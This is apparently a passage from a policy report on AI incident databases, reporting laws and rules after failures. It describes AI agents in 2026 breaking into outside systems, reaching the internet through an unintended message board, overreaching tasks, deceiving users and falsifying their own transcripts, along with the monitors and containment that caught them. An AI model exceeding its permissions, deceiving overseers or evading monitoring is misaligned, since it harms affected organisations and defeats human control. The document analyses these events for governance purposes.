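Software can also misclassify events. The OECD entry *AI Agents Escape Containment and Hack External Systems, Prompting Congressional Scrutiny* covers the security tests in which agents from OpenAI and Anthropic broke into other organisations' systems. Its AI-generated summary describes real cybersecurity breaches, but its AI-generated explanation classes the event as a hazard on the grounds that the article described no realised harm. The software seems to have classified the event by the article's emphasis, which was mainly on future dangers, rather than by what happened. Anyone counting only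 the monitor's incidents would miss this entry.

Human editors are slower, but they can tell when two articles describe the same event. Russo, Orlando and colleagues (2025), in *Automating AI Failure Tracking*, found 3,805 reports linked to the AI Incident Database's 815 incidents, or nearly five each. In one incident, a robot punctured a can of bear repellent in an Amazon warehouse in New Jersey. One headline reported that 54 workers were treated and another that 24 were sent to hospital, so a database without an editor might record two accidents.

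Russo and colleagues tested software that ranks past incidents by how closely their wording resembles that of a new report, so an editor can find the right match quickly. Using each report's full description as well as its title improved the ranking by 15 to 25 percentage points. Such tools would help the editors keep up, but they can't add facts the original articles lack.

The AI Incident Database has grown since then. It lists OpenAI's breach of the Medicare portal in Australia as incident 1707, although incident numbers don't reliably show how many entries it has.

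### What the AI databases can and cannot show

Stanford University's yearly *AI Index Report* uses these collections to follow trends. Its 2024 edition, drawing on the AI Incident Database, counted 123 incidents in 2023. The 2025 edition counted 233 in 2024 and described this as an increase of 56.4 per cent:

233 / 1.564 ≈ 149

The count for 2023 therefore rose from 123 to about 149 between the two editions, presumably because editors added older cases. If this happens every year, the most recent total is always too low.

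The rising totals show that the press reports more harm involving AI. This could happen even if AI systems had not become more dangerous, because many more people now use them and more journalists write about them. Calculating a rate of harm would require a measure of use, such as the number of conversations or agent tasks. Researchers can look up the number of road bridges in the United States, but AI developers do not publish comparable figures.

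Reliance on the press also affects which incidents are recorded. A wrongful arrest or a famous company attracts reporters, while a poor credit decision may go unnoticed even by the person it affects. Failures inside a developer's own systems are even harder to see. No journalist could have reported on the message board that OpenAI's agents set up in May 2026, because nobody outside the company knew about it. *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, from the research organisation Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), notes that the public learned of that year's agent incidents only through independent researchers, government testers, the companies that suffered break-ins and the developers themselves.

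*Scheming in the wild* (Shaffer Shane, Mylius and Hobbs, 2026) looks outside the usual news coverage for incidents of scheming, the covert pursuit of goals that a system's developers or users did not intend. It uses public online sources to search for scheming in real use, because behaviour that researchers provoke in a laboratory may not occur elsewhere.

These collections usually cannot establish a cause, because press articles rarely contain an agent's logs, its instructions or details of its training. Sidhu and colleagues describe a classification scheme, used in the AI Incident Database, that includes technical causes of failure. Its annotators sensibly mark each label as "known" or "potential", but a potential cause is only a hypothesis. The database hosts several such schemes, and its editors have not applied any of them to every entry.

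Even counting incidents is difficult. Sidhu and colleagues ask whether repeated failures of one model are one incident or many. Hundreds of agents joined the attack on Hugging Face, which a database could reasonably record as one incident, but an engineer estimating how often agents break rules would want to count each agent. Structural engineers face this problem less often because a collapse is usually a single event.

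Companies' own monitoring also misses incidents. Sidhu and colleagues cite an analysis of generative AI cloud services in which people, rather than automated monitors, reported 38.3 per cent of incidents. They also found no widely adopted system for collecting near misses in AI, so developers lack the kind of record that CROSS gives British engineers.

### METR's 44 agent incidents

METR, the non-profit that later investigated the Hugging Face attack, has built a smaller but more detailed collection. *Documented AI Agent Incidents* covers 44 cases in which an agent clearly acted against its user's intentions. It excludes tests designed to provoke such behaviour.

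| Source | Incidents |
|---|---|
| METR's own tests of models that developers shared | 18 |
| Anthropic's published reports on its models | 21 |
| An OpenAI blog post | 3 |
| Companies that shared cases anonymously | 2 |

METR scores each incident for overreach, meaning how far the agent knowingly exceeded its task, and for deception, meaning what it did to avoid detection. Each scale has four tiers, based on how much oversight would have been needed to catch or stop the agent. The lowest tier covers an agent that stays within its task, and the highest covers one that resists an active human investigation or an attempt to shut it down. An AI model, Claude Opus 4.7, then ranks the incidents within each tier.

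Twenty-five of the 44 incidents involved both overreach and deception. In five, the agent took steps that could have fooled the user even on closer inspection. No agent effectively disabled a monitor or erased evidence from the logs, so METR concluded that routine monitoring could have caught all of them if somebody had applied it.

This conclusion soon needed qualifying because agents in the Hugging Face attack falsified parts of their own transcripts. After that, developers could no longer assume that agents would leave their records unaltered.

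METR chose the 18 cases from its own tests because they looked interesting in a quick review, though it had found more than 100 solutions that it judged to be cheating. The collection therefore shows what agents can do, but not how often they do it or which developer has the worst models. Nearly half the cases come from Anthropic's reports, which may only mean that Anthropic published more detail. A ranking based on these numbers would make the company that disclosed the most look worse.

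METR gathered the cases for a wider assessment of agents that Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI used internally in February and March 2026. The companies gave METR access to some of their most capable models and to non-public information. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* concluded that such agents could plausibly start a small "rogue deployment" (a group of agents running without human knowledge or permission) but could not make it hard to shut down. METR expected such deployments to become substantially more robust in the coming months. Four months after the assessment period, hundreds of OpenAI's agents were working together on the Hugging Face attack. This is reasonable evidence that collecting minor cases and combining them with tests can give early warning of a serious one.

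Participating companies could withdraw silently before approving the release of their information, and could remove or anonymise non-public details, but they could not veto the report as a whole. METR admits that it sometimes left out unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor important to its assessment, partly because it needs good relations with the companies. It also could not rule out that companies had missed or withheld much more severe incidents. A legal duty to report is meant to make companies disclose the incidents they know about.

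### Duties to report

By December 2026 several governments had passed laws that require AI developers to report incidents, but most of the triggers depend on serious harm.

| Duty | Deadline | Recipient | What becomes public | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 73 | 2, 10 or 15 days, depending on the harm | National market surveillance authority | No duty to share lessons across the industry | August 2026 under the original timetable |
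| EU AI Act, Article 55, and the code of practice | "Without undue delay"; the code sets 2 to 15 days | The EU's AI Office | No duty to share lessons across the industry | In force |
| California, SB 53 | 15 days, or 24 hours if death or serious injury is imminent | Office of Emergency Services; another suitable authority in urgent cases | Yearly anonymised summary, starting in 2027 | In force since January 2026 |
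| New York, RAISE Act | 72 hours | A new office in the Department of Financial Services | Yearly report by that office | Takes effect at the start of 2027 |
| White House demand | Immediately | A federal channel still under construction | Not settled | Announced in October 2026; no statute |

Article 73 applies to "high-risk" AI systems, such as those used in hiring or medical devices. Providers must report serious incidents, which the Act defines as those that lead to death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of fundamental rights law, or serious harm to property or the environment. They have two days to report disruption of infrastructure, 10 to report a death and 15 in most other cases. They do not have to report near misses. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing the main requirements for high-risk systems.

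Article 55 of the EU AI Act applies to OpenAI, Anthropic and other developers of the most powerful general-purpose models. They must track serious incidents and report them "without undue delay" to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises such models. A voluntary code of practice sets specific deadlines, including five days for a serious cybersecurity breach.

*AI Goes Off Script* (Fischer and Presta, 2026) reports that OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face attack to the AI Office, which judged the disclosure insufficient and opened an investigation. It is unclear whether OpenAI had to report the attack. Nobody died, no critical infrastructure failed, and the damage to property may not have been serious enough to count. The Commission's guidance includes cybersecurity breaches among serious incidents, but it is not binding. The AI Office may therefore have to establish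 what the reporting duty covers in the first case where it tries to enforce it.

California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, requires developers of the most advanced models to report a "critical safety incident". There are four kinds:

- someone gains unauthorised access to a model's weights, the numbers that training produces, or alters or steals them, and this causes death or injury;
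- a catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm;
- a developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or injury;
- a model deceives its developer to evade controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk.

Only the last can cover an event that has not yet harmed anyone. The law reserves "catastrophic" for events on the scale of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, but it gives no measure of a "material" increase in that risk. Lawyers may therefore disagree about how to apply the clause, whereas engineers checking the same steel hanger should get the same answer. According to GovAI, California officials said the Hugging Face attack did not meet the threshold.

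Ziosi (2026), in *Trust but Verify*, argues that California's choices in implementing SB 53 will affect AI governance elsewhere. Two states have already borrowed the law's definition of a reportable incident. New York lawmakers first proposed to cover incidents that killed or seriously injured at least 100 people or did $1 billion in damage, then adopted California's wording. Illinois's SB 315 uses essentially the same definition. Both states' laws take effect at the start of 2027 and shorten the reporting deadline to 72 hours. Fischer and Presta conclude that no agent breakout so far has clearly met the definition, so the shorter deadline would have made no difference to the incidents of 2026.

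No federal law in the United States clearly requires a developer to report such an incident. In October 2026, however, the White House's new Super Intelligence Force, a task force on advanced AI, told companies to report rogue behaviour and correct it immediately. *Trump AI directive sparks questions* (Gold, 2026) reported that a minor case prompted this instruction. Between May and August, an Anthropic model that was supposed to complete a practice form submitted 20 incomplete visa applications to the State Department, which processed none of them.

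The task force adopted its charter on 15 October, according to *White House's AI task force gets to work* (Gold, 2026). This gave it 120 days, until mid-February 2027, to settle how the government should handle the technology. Emil Michael, a senior defence official, is to build the reporting system. *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026) reports that the task force warned companies it would not tolerate late notification, but did not discuss new laws or rules at its first meeting. The demand for prompt notification therefore has political force but no legal penalty, though developers that depend on government contracts or goodwill may comply anyway.

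The day after that meeting, NIST, the National Security Agency and the federal cybersecurity agency published voluntary guidance with a much broader trigger. They define a control incident as an event in which an agent takes significant actions that nobody instructed and that compromise the limits its operator set, even if nobody outside the company is affected. A control near miss stops short of this but creates a foreseeable or imminent risk of it. The agencies also ask developers to preserve evidence, keep logs that are hard to alter, and analyse root causes before restarting a system, according to *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026).

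The incident definitions that cover early warnings are voluntary, and most of the binding ones apply only after an accident. In May, for example, an agent used OpenAI's message board and reached the internet without permission, two months before the attack on Hugging Face. Under the federal guidance, this was at least a near miss. It injured nobody and caused no significant damage, so it would probably not have triggered a report under any of the state or EU laws.

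Broader reporting duties would have drawbacks. Hoefer points out that regulators and opposing lawyers can learn from a candid report exactly what a company knew and when. Fear of such exposure also kept files from the University of Maryland. In November the task force urged federal agencies to limit the liability of companies that report critical incidents, according to *White House Eases AI Liability to Boost Incident Reporting*, on the news page of the software company Emergent. A duty to report every odd action by an AI agent could also give officials too many trivial cases. They would need enough staff to sort the reports, as CROSS's panel does, or the useful ones would go unread.

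### The Medicare portal breach

On 19 June 2026 an OpenAI agent that was researching medical spending broke into a statistics portal run by Services Australia, the agency responsible for Medicare. The agent retrieved public and non-public data, but OpenAI found no evidence that it had seen patients' records. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs what happened next, using emails and text messages that the government later released to parliament.

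| Date in 2026 | Event | Days since the breach |
|---|---|---|
| 19 June | The agent breaches the portal | 0 |
| 12 August | By this date, OpenAI's security team has documented the breach | 54 |
| 10 September | OpenAI emails Services Australia | 83 |
| 11 September | Agency staff find the email in a daily check | 84 |
| 15 September | The agency confirms the vulnerability | 88 |
| 19 September | The prime minister's office and national cybersecurity officials have been told | 92 |

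OpenAI found the breach only after the Hugging Face attack, when it searched the records of billions of test and training runs. It then waited about four weeks to tell the agency. In *How we will do better for Australia* (28 September 2026), OpenAI apologised for the breach and for its response. According to Fischer and Presta, it admitted that it should have shared preliminary findings before completing its investigation.

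A deadline of 72 hours from discovery would have required a report by 15 August, and a 15-day deadline would have required one by 27 August. Either would have cut the delay by weeks. But reporting deadlines generally start only when a company becomes aware of an incident, and 54 of the 83 days before the email had passed by the date OpenAI is known to have documented the breach. Detection also took up most of the delay when an Anthropic model sent a false tip to the Philadelphia police in July. Anthropic detected it in late September and told the police in early October. Unless the law also requires companies to monitor their agents and search their logs, a strict deadline gives them no reason to look for incidents sooner and may even give them a reason not to look.

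Some of the delay was on the Australian side. OpenAI emailed an address for tip-offs from the public, and almost 36 hours passed before anyone at Services Australia read the message. The prime minister's office learned of the breach nine days after the email. EconoTimes' *Australia Accepts 18 AI Review Recommendations on Cyber Risks* (2026) reported that Australia has since announced plans for a duty to report AI incidents, but that the government review of the breach did not create one. Any such law would also need to name an office that reads the reports immediately and knows whom to notify.

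## What rules AI failures have produced so far

A report tells officials that something went wrong, but it does not tell the next developer what to build differently. Collapses changed design codes because somebody turned a finding into a requirement, such as the 56 pounds per square foot of wind pressure that followed the Tay Bridge inquiry. Four rules that followed AI failures come closest to doing the same:

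- a federal order of 2021 that makes companies report crashes of automated cars;
- the limits that OpenAI put on its own training and testing in 2026;
- ten practices that three US agencies published in October 2026;
- a California law of 2025 on companion chatbots.

None of them passes all five parts of the test for a general rule.

| | Names a hazard | Check before use | Binds every developer | Enforcer can refuse approval | Existing stock |
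|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crash reporting order | No, it lists outcomes to report | No, it applies after a crash | Yes, every company the regulator names | No, but it can fine | Covered |
| OpenAI's rules | Yes | Partly | No | Only inside OpenAI | Covered |
| Federal practices | Yes | Partly, with few figures | No | No | Covered |
| California chatbot law | Yes | Partly | Yes, in California, with exceptions | No | Covered |

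Building codes are usually weakest on existing structures, but all four of these AI rules cover systems already in use. Strengthening the piers of an old bridge takes years and a lot of money, while a developer can often change every copy of a program within days. The AI rules are weakest on checking systems before use and on the power to refuse approval.

### The Uber crash in Tempe

The best-investigated AI failure led to the least rulemaking. On the night of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car struck and killed Elaine Herzberg as she walked her bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. It was the first death involving an autonomous test vehicle, according to AZPM, an Arizona public broadcaster. The car was driving itself at 45 miles an hour, with an operator behind the wheel to take over if necessary.

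The NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) found that the software detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before impact but never recognised her as a pedestrian or predicted her path. Uber had not programmed the car to recognise and react to jaywalkers, as Fortune (2019) reported from the investigators' documents.

The car had plenty of room to stop. At 45 miles an hour it covered about 20.1 metres a second. If a driver takes 1.5 seconds to react and then brakes hard on a dry road, slowing by 7 metres per second every second:

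distance when the software detected her ≈ 20.1 × 5.6 ≈ 113 m

distance needed to stop ≈ 20.1 × 1.5 + 20.1² / (2 × 7) ≈ 30 + 29 = 59 m

Uber had switched off the Volvo's own collision warning and automatic emergency braking. It had also designed its software not to brake hard once a collision was unavoidable, although braking would still have reduced the force of the impact. Emergency braking therefore depended on the operator, who was looking at her phone.

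The board gave the operator's failure to watch the road as the probable cause. It also listed Uber's contributions: inadequate risk assessment, poor supervision of operators, and no adequate remedy for automation complacency (the tendency to stop paying attention to a machine that usually works). It traced all of these to Uber's inadequate safety culture. It also criticised Arizona for insufficient oversight of the tests.

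The NTSB recommended much more than telling operators to put their phones away, which is all that a rule based only on the probable cause would have done. It asked the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal regulator of vehicle safety, to require a safety self-assessment from every company testing automated cars on public roads, and to judge whether each company's safeguards were appropriate. It asked Arizona to make developers apply for a testing permit with a plan for managing inattentive operators, and to have experts evaluate the plan before granting the permit. Together these proposals would have passed most of the five-part test, because they named a hazard, bound every developer and gave officials the power to refuse. They set no pass mark, so the experts would have had to decide what counted as a good plan.

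NHTSA (2020) rejected the federal proposal on 6 March 2020, 86 days after the NTSB notified it. The agency wrote that developers had not agreed on how to evaluate such information for safety, and that voluntary disclosure was the best and quickest approach. Because NHTSA had to answer within 90 days, it explained its decision publicly, but it did not make a rule.

NHTSA's reason had some merit, since compulsory reports may be only paperwork if nobody knows how to judge them. But a regulator that waits for developers to agree gives them little reason to do so. Compulsory reports would also have given NHTSA examples to use in working out a standard. In 1881 the Tay committee chose a figure for wind pressure before engineers had settled how wind acts on a bridge.

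California already had part of what the NTSB wanted, because it required a permit for testing automated cars. In December 2016 it revoked the registrations of Uber's cars because Uber had no permit, and Uber moved the cars to Arizona. A state rule can bind every developer within the state and still not cover the tests that most need it, because developers can move them to another state.

### The federal crash reporting order

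In June 2021 NHTSA ordered dozens of named manufacturers and operators to report crashes. The order covers both fully automated cars and driver-assistance systems that steer and control speed while a person supervises. A company must report certain crashes involving driver assistance if the system was in use within 30 seconds of the impact.

NHTSA's 2021 crash-reporting order came three years after the Tempe crash, which was at most part of the reason for it. By then NHTSA was also investigating collisions involving Tesla's driver-assistance system. The order requires companies to report crashes, whereas the NTSB had asked for a safety assessment before a company tests a car.

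NHTSA loosened its crash-reporting order in 2025. Companies now have five days instead of one to report a serious crash. They no longer have to report a minor crash of an automated car that causes less than $1,000 of damage, or a driver-assistance crash whose only serious result was a tow. NHTSA reasonably wanted to remove duplicate and unimportant reports, but the change makes the record harder to use, because a fall in reports after June 2025 may reflect the new thresholds rather than safer cars. The order also doesn't require companies to report the miles they drive, so the reports alone cannot give a crash rate.

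NHTSA enforces the duty to report crashes. In October 2023, a car in San Francisco knocked a pedestrian into the path of a driverless car belonging to Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The Cruise car hit her and dragged her about 20 feet. Cruise's first reports to NHTSA left out the dragging, and in 2024 the company agreed to pay a $1.5 million penalty.

Cruise also recalled the software in all 950 of its cars so that they would stay still after a similar collision. A recall reaches products already in use far more reliably than most building codes reach existing buildings. But it applies to only one manufacturer's product, so Cruise's did not require other companies to check how their own cars behave after hitting someone, though any driverless car could face the same situation. California suspended Cruise's driverless permits within weeks. Its permit system, which predates both crashes,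 gave officials the power to refuse approval, a power the NTSB had wanted Arizona to have.

### OpenAI's rules after the summer of 2026

OpenAI changed its own rules in stages after its agents attacked Hugging Face in July 2026. It first paused its most advanced models in research systems where they could run code or use tools that could reach the internet. According to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), published on 18 August, it then paused reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) for two weeks on the latest models it planned to release. It also put its largest planned training run on hold.

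The same document describes a new monitoring system. Detectors inspect a model's internal activity as it produces each token and pass suspicious cases to more powerful automated investigators. The system alerts staff if these investigators find a likely breach of a critical security boundary. If staff can't establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false, OpenAI expects them to pause the work.

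On 20 September, an OpenAI research model in training gained limited access to the internet. Monitors flagged it within 15 minutes and a person began checking three minutes later, but nobody stopped the job for two and a half hours, according to a Japanese news report, 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026). If the alert fell under the August rule, staff took about five times as long as the rule allowed. The detectors worked much better than in July, but the decision to stop was again the weak point. OpenAI suspended training and evaluation of its most capable models until 1 October.

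OpenAI then removed two of the conditions behind these incidents. Campbell (2026) reported on 23 October, in *OpenAI says it's cutting off internet access for frontier model training*, that OpenAI would no longer let its most advanced models reach the internet during training. OpenAI also built a central control room that can halt a research job's model output within 35 seconds of an order. The halt acts on the system that supplies the output, so it works even if a researcher's program has no stop function. The output also stops if the control room fails.

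According to 日本時事新聞, the 35-second delay arises because the system stores each permission for a short time before checking it again. The figure resembles the pass mark in a design code because anyone with access could time it, but it describes how fast the equipment works and is not an estimate of how much harm an agent could do in that time. Another developer would have no reason to choose 35 seconds over 10 or 60.

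OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on 18 November, divides a model's life into research, use by staff and release to the public. A model has to pass a safety review before it moves to the next stage. In the research stage, OpenAI relies mainly on containment, because it does not yet trust a model's training to prevent harm.

OpenAI also wants developers to write safety cases, which are structured arguments, supported by evidence, that a system is safe enough to use. Its September paper, *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, argues that developers should have to document safety before continuing any advanced reinforcement learning run. It calls full safety cases "an aspirational north star" and acknowledges that AI developers will struggle to make them as rigorous as those for aircraft or nuclear power. NHTSA's 2020 objection applies here too, because somebody has to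 judge whether the argument is good enough, and developers and regulators have not agreed on how.

At OpenAI, an internal safety advisory group may examine decisions at each stage, and a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board oversees them. Singh (2026) had argued for something like this review in *Detecting AI Agent Failures Is Not Enough to Govern Them*. He warned that repairing a broken service can become a sufficient excuse for carrying on. He wanted a safety team with the authority to refuse a restart, a written record of the reasons for allowing one, and a way for people outside the company to scrutinise those judgements. An internal review could meet the first two demands, but it cannot provide outside scrutiny by itself.

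### Whether other developers followed

Anthropic made comparable changes. It paused external cybersecurity tests of its unreleased models for about a month, then resumed them with new safeguards, according to The News International's *Anthropic resumes external AI model testing after security breach incidents* (2026). Southern (2026) reported in *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* that the company cut off live web access for its internal evaluations in October.

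The October change followed minor events. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes cases in which Claude submitted a sensitive form on a real website or worked around restrictions on data. Anthropic judged that these cases had minimal impact and were much less severe than the break-ins it had disclosed earlier. Making a change in response to minor cases is a good sign, because structural engineers have often ignored small failures until a large one followed.

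OpenAI and Anthropic announced similar bans, but OpenAI's applies to training and Anthropic's applies to internal evaluations. Google and Meta, which had similar incidents, do not appear to have published comparable rules. The fact that two developers chose similar precautions is evidence that the precautions make sense. However, either company could reverse its decision next year, and their choice does not oblige other developers to do the same.

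Cost gives AI companies a reason to stop monitoring their models. OpenAI estimates that monitoring adds roughly 20 per cent to the computing needed to run the models it monitors. A job that costs a competitor without monitoring $100 million in computing would cost OpenAI about $120 million. Building codes remove this disadvantage by making every builder pay for the same fireproofing.

OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* argues that the company's incidents show the need for stronger standards across the industry, and that governments should require developers to secure the systems they control. Such requirements would benefit a company that has already paid for its safeguards, because its rivals would have to buy them too, but that doesn't make the argument wrong.

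### The federal practices of October 2026

The closest thing to a common text is *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026), from NIST, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA). "Super intelligence" is the administration's term for advanced AI. The document sets out ten practices in five stages.

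| Stage | What the agencies ask developers to do |
|---|---|
| Prepare | Build technical controls, and make staff ready to respond |
| Detect | Monitor for unexpected activity, and secure the monitors themselves |
| Respond | Keep and analyse evidence, and shut down the activity |
| Recover | Verify and strengthen containment before agents resume work |
| Report | Coordinate with those affected, notify the government and inform the public |

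Some of the rules are quite specific. Developers should give an agent only the access its task needs, confine communication between agents to intended channels and, where possible, let agents reach only approved network addresses. They should assume that agents will frequently find and exploit weaknesses and mistakes in a system's configuration. They should also run incident drills and give outsiders a way to report incidents.

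The introduction mentions incidents during training and evaluation but doesn't name a company. Several of the practices closely fit the events of 2026, in which OpenAI's agents used an unintended channel as a message board, OpenAI restarted tests before securing the environment, and Anthropic's tests ran with a configuration error. Not all of the work was a response to those events. NIST's *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026) describes a meeting of more than 400 people on 14 May, two months before the attack on Hugging Face.

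All ten practices are voluntary, and few set a measurable standard for compliance. The agencies ask for a way to stop agents "rapidly" but don't set a time limit, and they leave severity scores for future work, so two inspectors could easily disagree about whether a developer had complied. But an inspector could check a list of approved network addresses almost as easily as the spacing of wall studs.

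Lawmakers could make the voluntary October practices mandatory, as they do when they adopt building standards. Texas already gives companies a legal defence if they substantially follow NIST's general framework for AI risk. NIST also plans to update its main guidelines on responding to cybersecurity incidents, which are widely used. A government department could also write the October practices into its contracts with AI developers.

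### California's companion chatbot law

SB 243, which California adopted in October 2025, is the only one of the four rules that sets binding requirements for how a product behaves. It followed deaths that families blamed on chatbots, including the suicides of two teenagers whose families sued. Sewell Setzer III, a 14-year-old in Florida, died in February 2024 after months of conversations on Character.AI, a service that lets people talk to fictional characters. Adam Raine, a 16-year-old in California, died in April 2025 after long conversations with ChatGPT.

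The law has applied since January 2026 to chatbots designed to meet a user's social needs. It excludes others, such as customer service bots. An operator must:

- tell users that the chatbot is AI if a reasonable person might think it was human;
- have and publish a protocol for preventing content about suicide and self-harm, which includes referring users at risk to a crisis service;
- remind users it knows to be minors, at least every three hours, to take a break and that they are not talking to a person;
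- take reasonable measures to keep sexually explicit material from those minors;
- report each year, from July 2027, how many crisis referrals it made.

Some of these duties are easier to check than others. A tester can time the three-hour reminder and read the published protocol, but the law doesn't specify how well the protocol must work. No agency approves a chatbot before release, and anyone injured by a violation can sue for actual damages or $1,000 per violation, whichever is greater, so enforcement mostly comes after harm.

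The law does not rest on an established cause. No independent body investigated either death the way the NTSB investigates a crash. Character.AI agreed in January 2026 to settle the Setzer family's case, so no court decided whether the chatbot caused Setzer's death. Suicide usually has several causes, so it is hard to say what would have happened without the chatbot.

Public evidence raises doubts about the main measures in SB 243. Kevin Roose reported in The New York Times in October 2024 that Setzer knew the character he talked to was not a real person, so a reminder of that would have told him nothing new. OpenAI has argued in court that ChatGPT directed Raine to seek help more than 100 times. If that is right, referrals alone were not enough. OpenAI acknowledged in August 2025 that its safeguards can become less reliable in long conversations. This is a possible technical cause, and a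 regulator could respond by requiring companies to test how a chatbot responds to a user in crisis after several hours of conversation as well as in the first few minutes. SB 243 does not require such a test.

Lawmakers may still have been right to act, as Congress was when it ordered bridge inspections after the Silver Bridge collapse. Reminders are easy to add and may help a child who does believe the character is real. New York had already passed a similar law that also requires a reminder every three hours. But nobody derived the three-hour interval from an experiment, and like the skyscraper fireproofing values, it is easy to check but rests on little evidence.

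### How quickly general rules are emerging

Hoefer is optimistic about events since the summer. He argues that parts of the US government are now building what researchers have long recommended, with shared definitions and a place to send reports. The speed of the work supports his view, since the agencies published their practices three months after the attack on Hugging Face. British engineers waited about eighteen months for a wind pressure figure after the Tay Bridge fell, and American engineers waited eleven years for the guide on ship collisions.

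Covino, Mittelsteadt and O'Brien point out in *The OpenAI/Hugging Face Incident* that even when the state reporting laws apply, which they probably did not in this case, they require little more than a summary. What officials and the public learn therefore depends on what developers volunteer. The criticism also extends to the agencies' practices and the companies' new rules, which are voluntary too. The response was quick partly because no one had to agree to much.

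By the standards of structural engineering, five months is too soon to count the lack of a binding rule as a failure. The Tempe crash is a better guide to what may happen next, because more time has passed. An independent investigator published the cause and made a specific recommendation to a regulator with the power to act. Yet when NHTSA loosened its reporting order in 2025, seven years after the crash, it still relied on voluntary safety assessments. Better investigations of AI agents would help, but the Tempe case suggests they may not lead to binding rules on their own.

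For now, the rules on AI agents are better described as company fixes and reporting duties than as general rules. The most likely exception is the limit on network access. OpenAI and Anthropic each adopted a version of it, three agencies wrote a version down, and an inspector could check it before a training run begins. It would become a general rule if a law or contract applied it to everyone.

### Shared catalogues of software weaknesses

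Security engineers have drawn general lessons from ordinary software for decades, even though programs differ from one another. This counts against one objection to comparing AI with structural engineering, which is that every AI system is different, so a lesson from one cannot apply to the next.

MITRE, an American non-profit research organisation, runs two public lists of security flaws. Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE), which began in 1999, lists individual flaws in particular products. Common Weakness Enumeration (CWE), which began in 2006, lists the types of mistake behind those flaws and now has more than 900 entries. A CWE entry is therefore more like a general safety requirement than a report of one incident.

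Entry 89, for example, describes programs that insert a user's text directly into a database command. An attacker can then type a command where the programmer expected a name. Programmers can prevent this by sending the command and the user's text to the database separately. The same fix works in an online shop and a hospital's records system, whoever wrote them, and a reviewer can check for it before release.

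However, nobody is required to follow a catalogue, and programmers still make this mistake. Binding rules came later and apply only to some organisations. Since 2021, CISA has required federal civilian agencies to meet deadlines for fixing listed flaws that attackers are already exploiting. From December 2027, about 21 years after the first list of weaknesses, the European Union's Cyber Resilience Act is due to require makers of most connected products to sell them without known exploitable vulnerabilities.

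Much of what went wrong in the 2026 incidents would already fit such a catalogue. Excessive permissions, unmonitored shared services and unintended network connections are familiar faults in ordinary software, and AI developers do not need a new science to fix them. The agencies' practices refer throughout to NIST's existing cybersecurity framework.

The behaviour of the models is harder to catalogue. MITRE has added an entry for programs that fail to separate trusted instructions from other text they pass to a language model, which lets an outsider insert commands. That entry covers attacks, but in a control incident the agent exceeds its limits without anyone telling it to. A programmer can find and rewrite the line of code that mixes a command with a user's text, but there is no such line behind a model's tendency to keep breaking rules when a task is impossible. So far, developers can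 only estimate how often that tendency appears in tests.

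## Proposed investigators, data sharing and root-cause standards for AI

Shared records of failures, investigators who could demand evidence, and committees that turned findings into code helped engineers learn from collapses. In AI, investigations and most records still depend on what developers choose to release. During 2026, lawmakers, researchers and insurers proposed stronger arrangements, mostly as bills in the US Congress, but none of these bills had become law by early December. Any that Congress has not passed when its term ends in January 2027 will lapse. Democrats won both the House and the Senate in November (Starks, 2026, *What Democratic control of Congress means for cybersecurity*), so the next Congress may favour different bills.

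### A federal investigator

Mackenzie Arnold and Stephan Llerena of the Institute for Law & AI, a legal research organisation, argued in The Guardian in September 2026 for a federal body that could compel documents and testimony after a serious AI incident. Common Dreams' *'Urgency Is Real'* summarises their case that no government agency had both the mandate and the expertise to investigate the attack on Hugging Face, and that, as far as they knew, everyone who had examined it did so with OpenAI's consent. The claim about consent is slightly too strong, since Hugging Face analysed its own logs, but nobody could see OpenAI's side of the attack without OpenAI's permission.

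Arnold and Llerena would protect developers by limiting the investigator's powers. The investigator could open an inquiry only after a clear trigger and would have to confine it to that incident. One agency would have priority, so that a company did not face several inquiries at once. Even with the restriction to one incident, an investigator should be able to trace a cause as far back as it goes. The agents that attacked Hugging Face in July had been misusing OpenAI's systems since May, and an inquiry confined to July would repeat the main weakness of the METR and Redwood investigation.

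Democratic Senator Ed Markey introduced a bill to create such a body that month. Johnson (2026), in *New bill would create federal investigative body for AI-driven hacks*, describes a five-member Cybersecurity and AI Board of Investigations. The president would appoint members to five-year terms, subject to Senate confirmation, and no more than three could be from one party. The board could subpoena witnesses and would employ engineers, malware analysts and forensic specialists. Like the NTSB, it would not assign legal fault.

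Markey's board would review attacks by AI agents that affect federal information systems or critical infrastructure. It is unclear whether the attack on Hugging Face, a private company, would qualify. The board could also examine near misses and weaknesses in the AI supply chain, which might include those in a platform that distributes models. But it would have no reason to investigate a sycophantic chatbot or a death after months of conversation with a chatbot, because neither involves a hack.

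In November, a bipartisan group proposed a cyber and AI review board after a series of technology outages (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Bipartisan bill would create cyber and AI review board*). Lawmakers also proposed safeguards for the AI agents that federal agencies use, and closer coordination between technology providers and CISA. Support from both parties improves a review board's chances of surviving the change of Congress.

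Some Republicans doubt that new laws are the answer and complain that the federal government does not enforce existing ones, as Johnson (2026) reported in *House Dems foreshadow an aggressive tone on AI, regulation*. This is a fair criticism of lawmakers who keep adding duties, but enforcement and investigation do different jobs. Enforcement officials check whether somebody broke a rule. After the Ronan Point collapse, they would have found few violations, because the fault lay in the regulations, which the designers had followed.

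### The Cyber Safety Review Board

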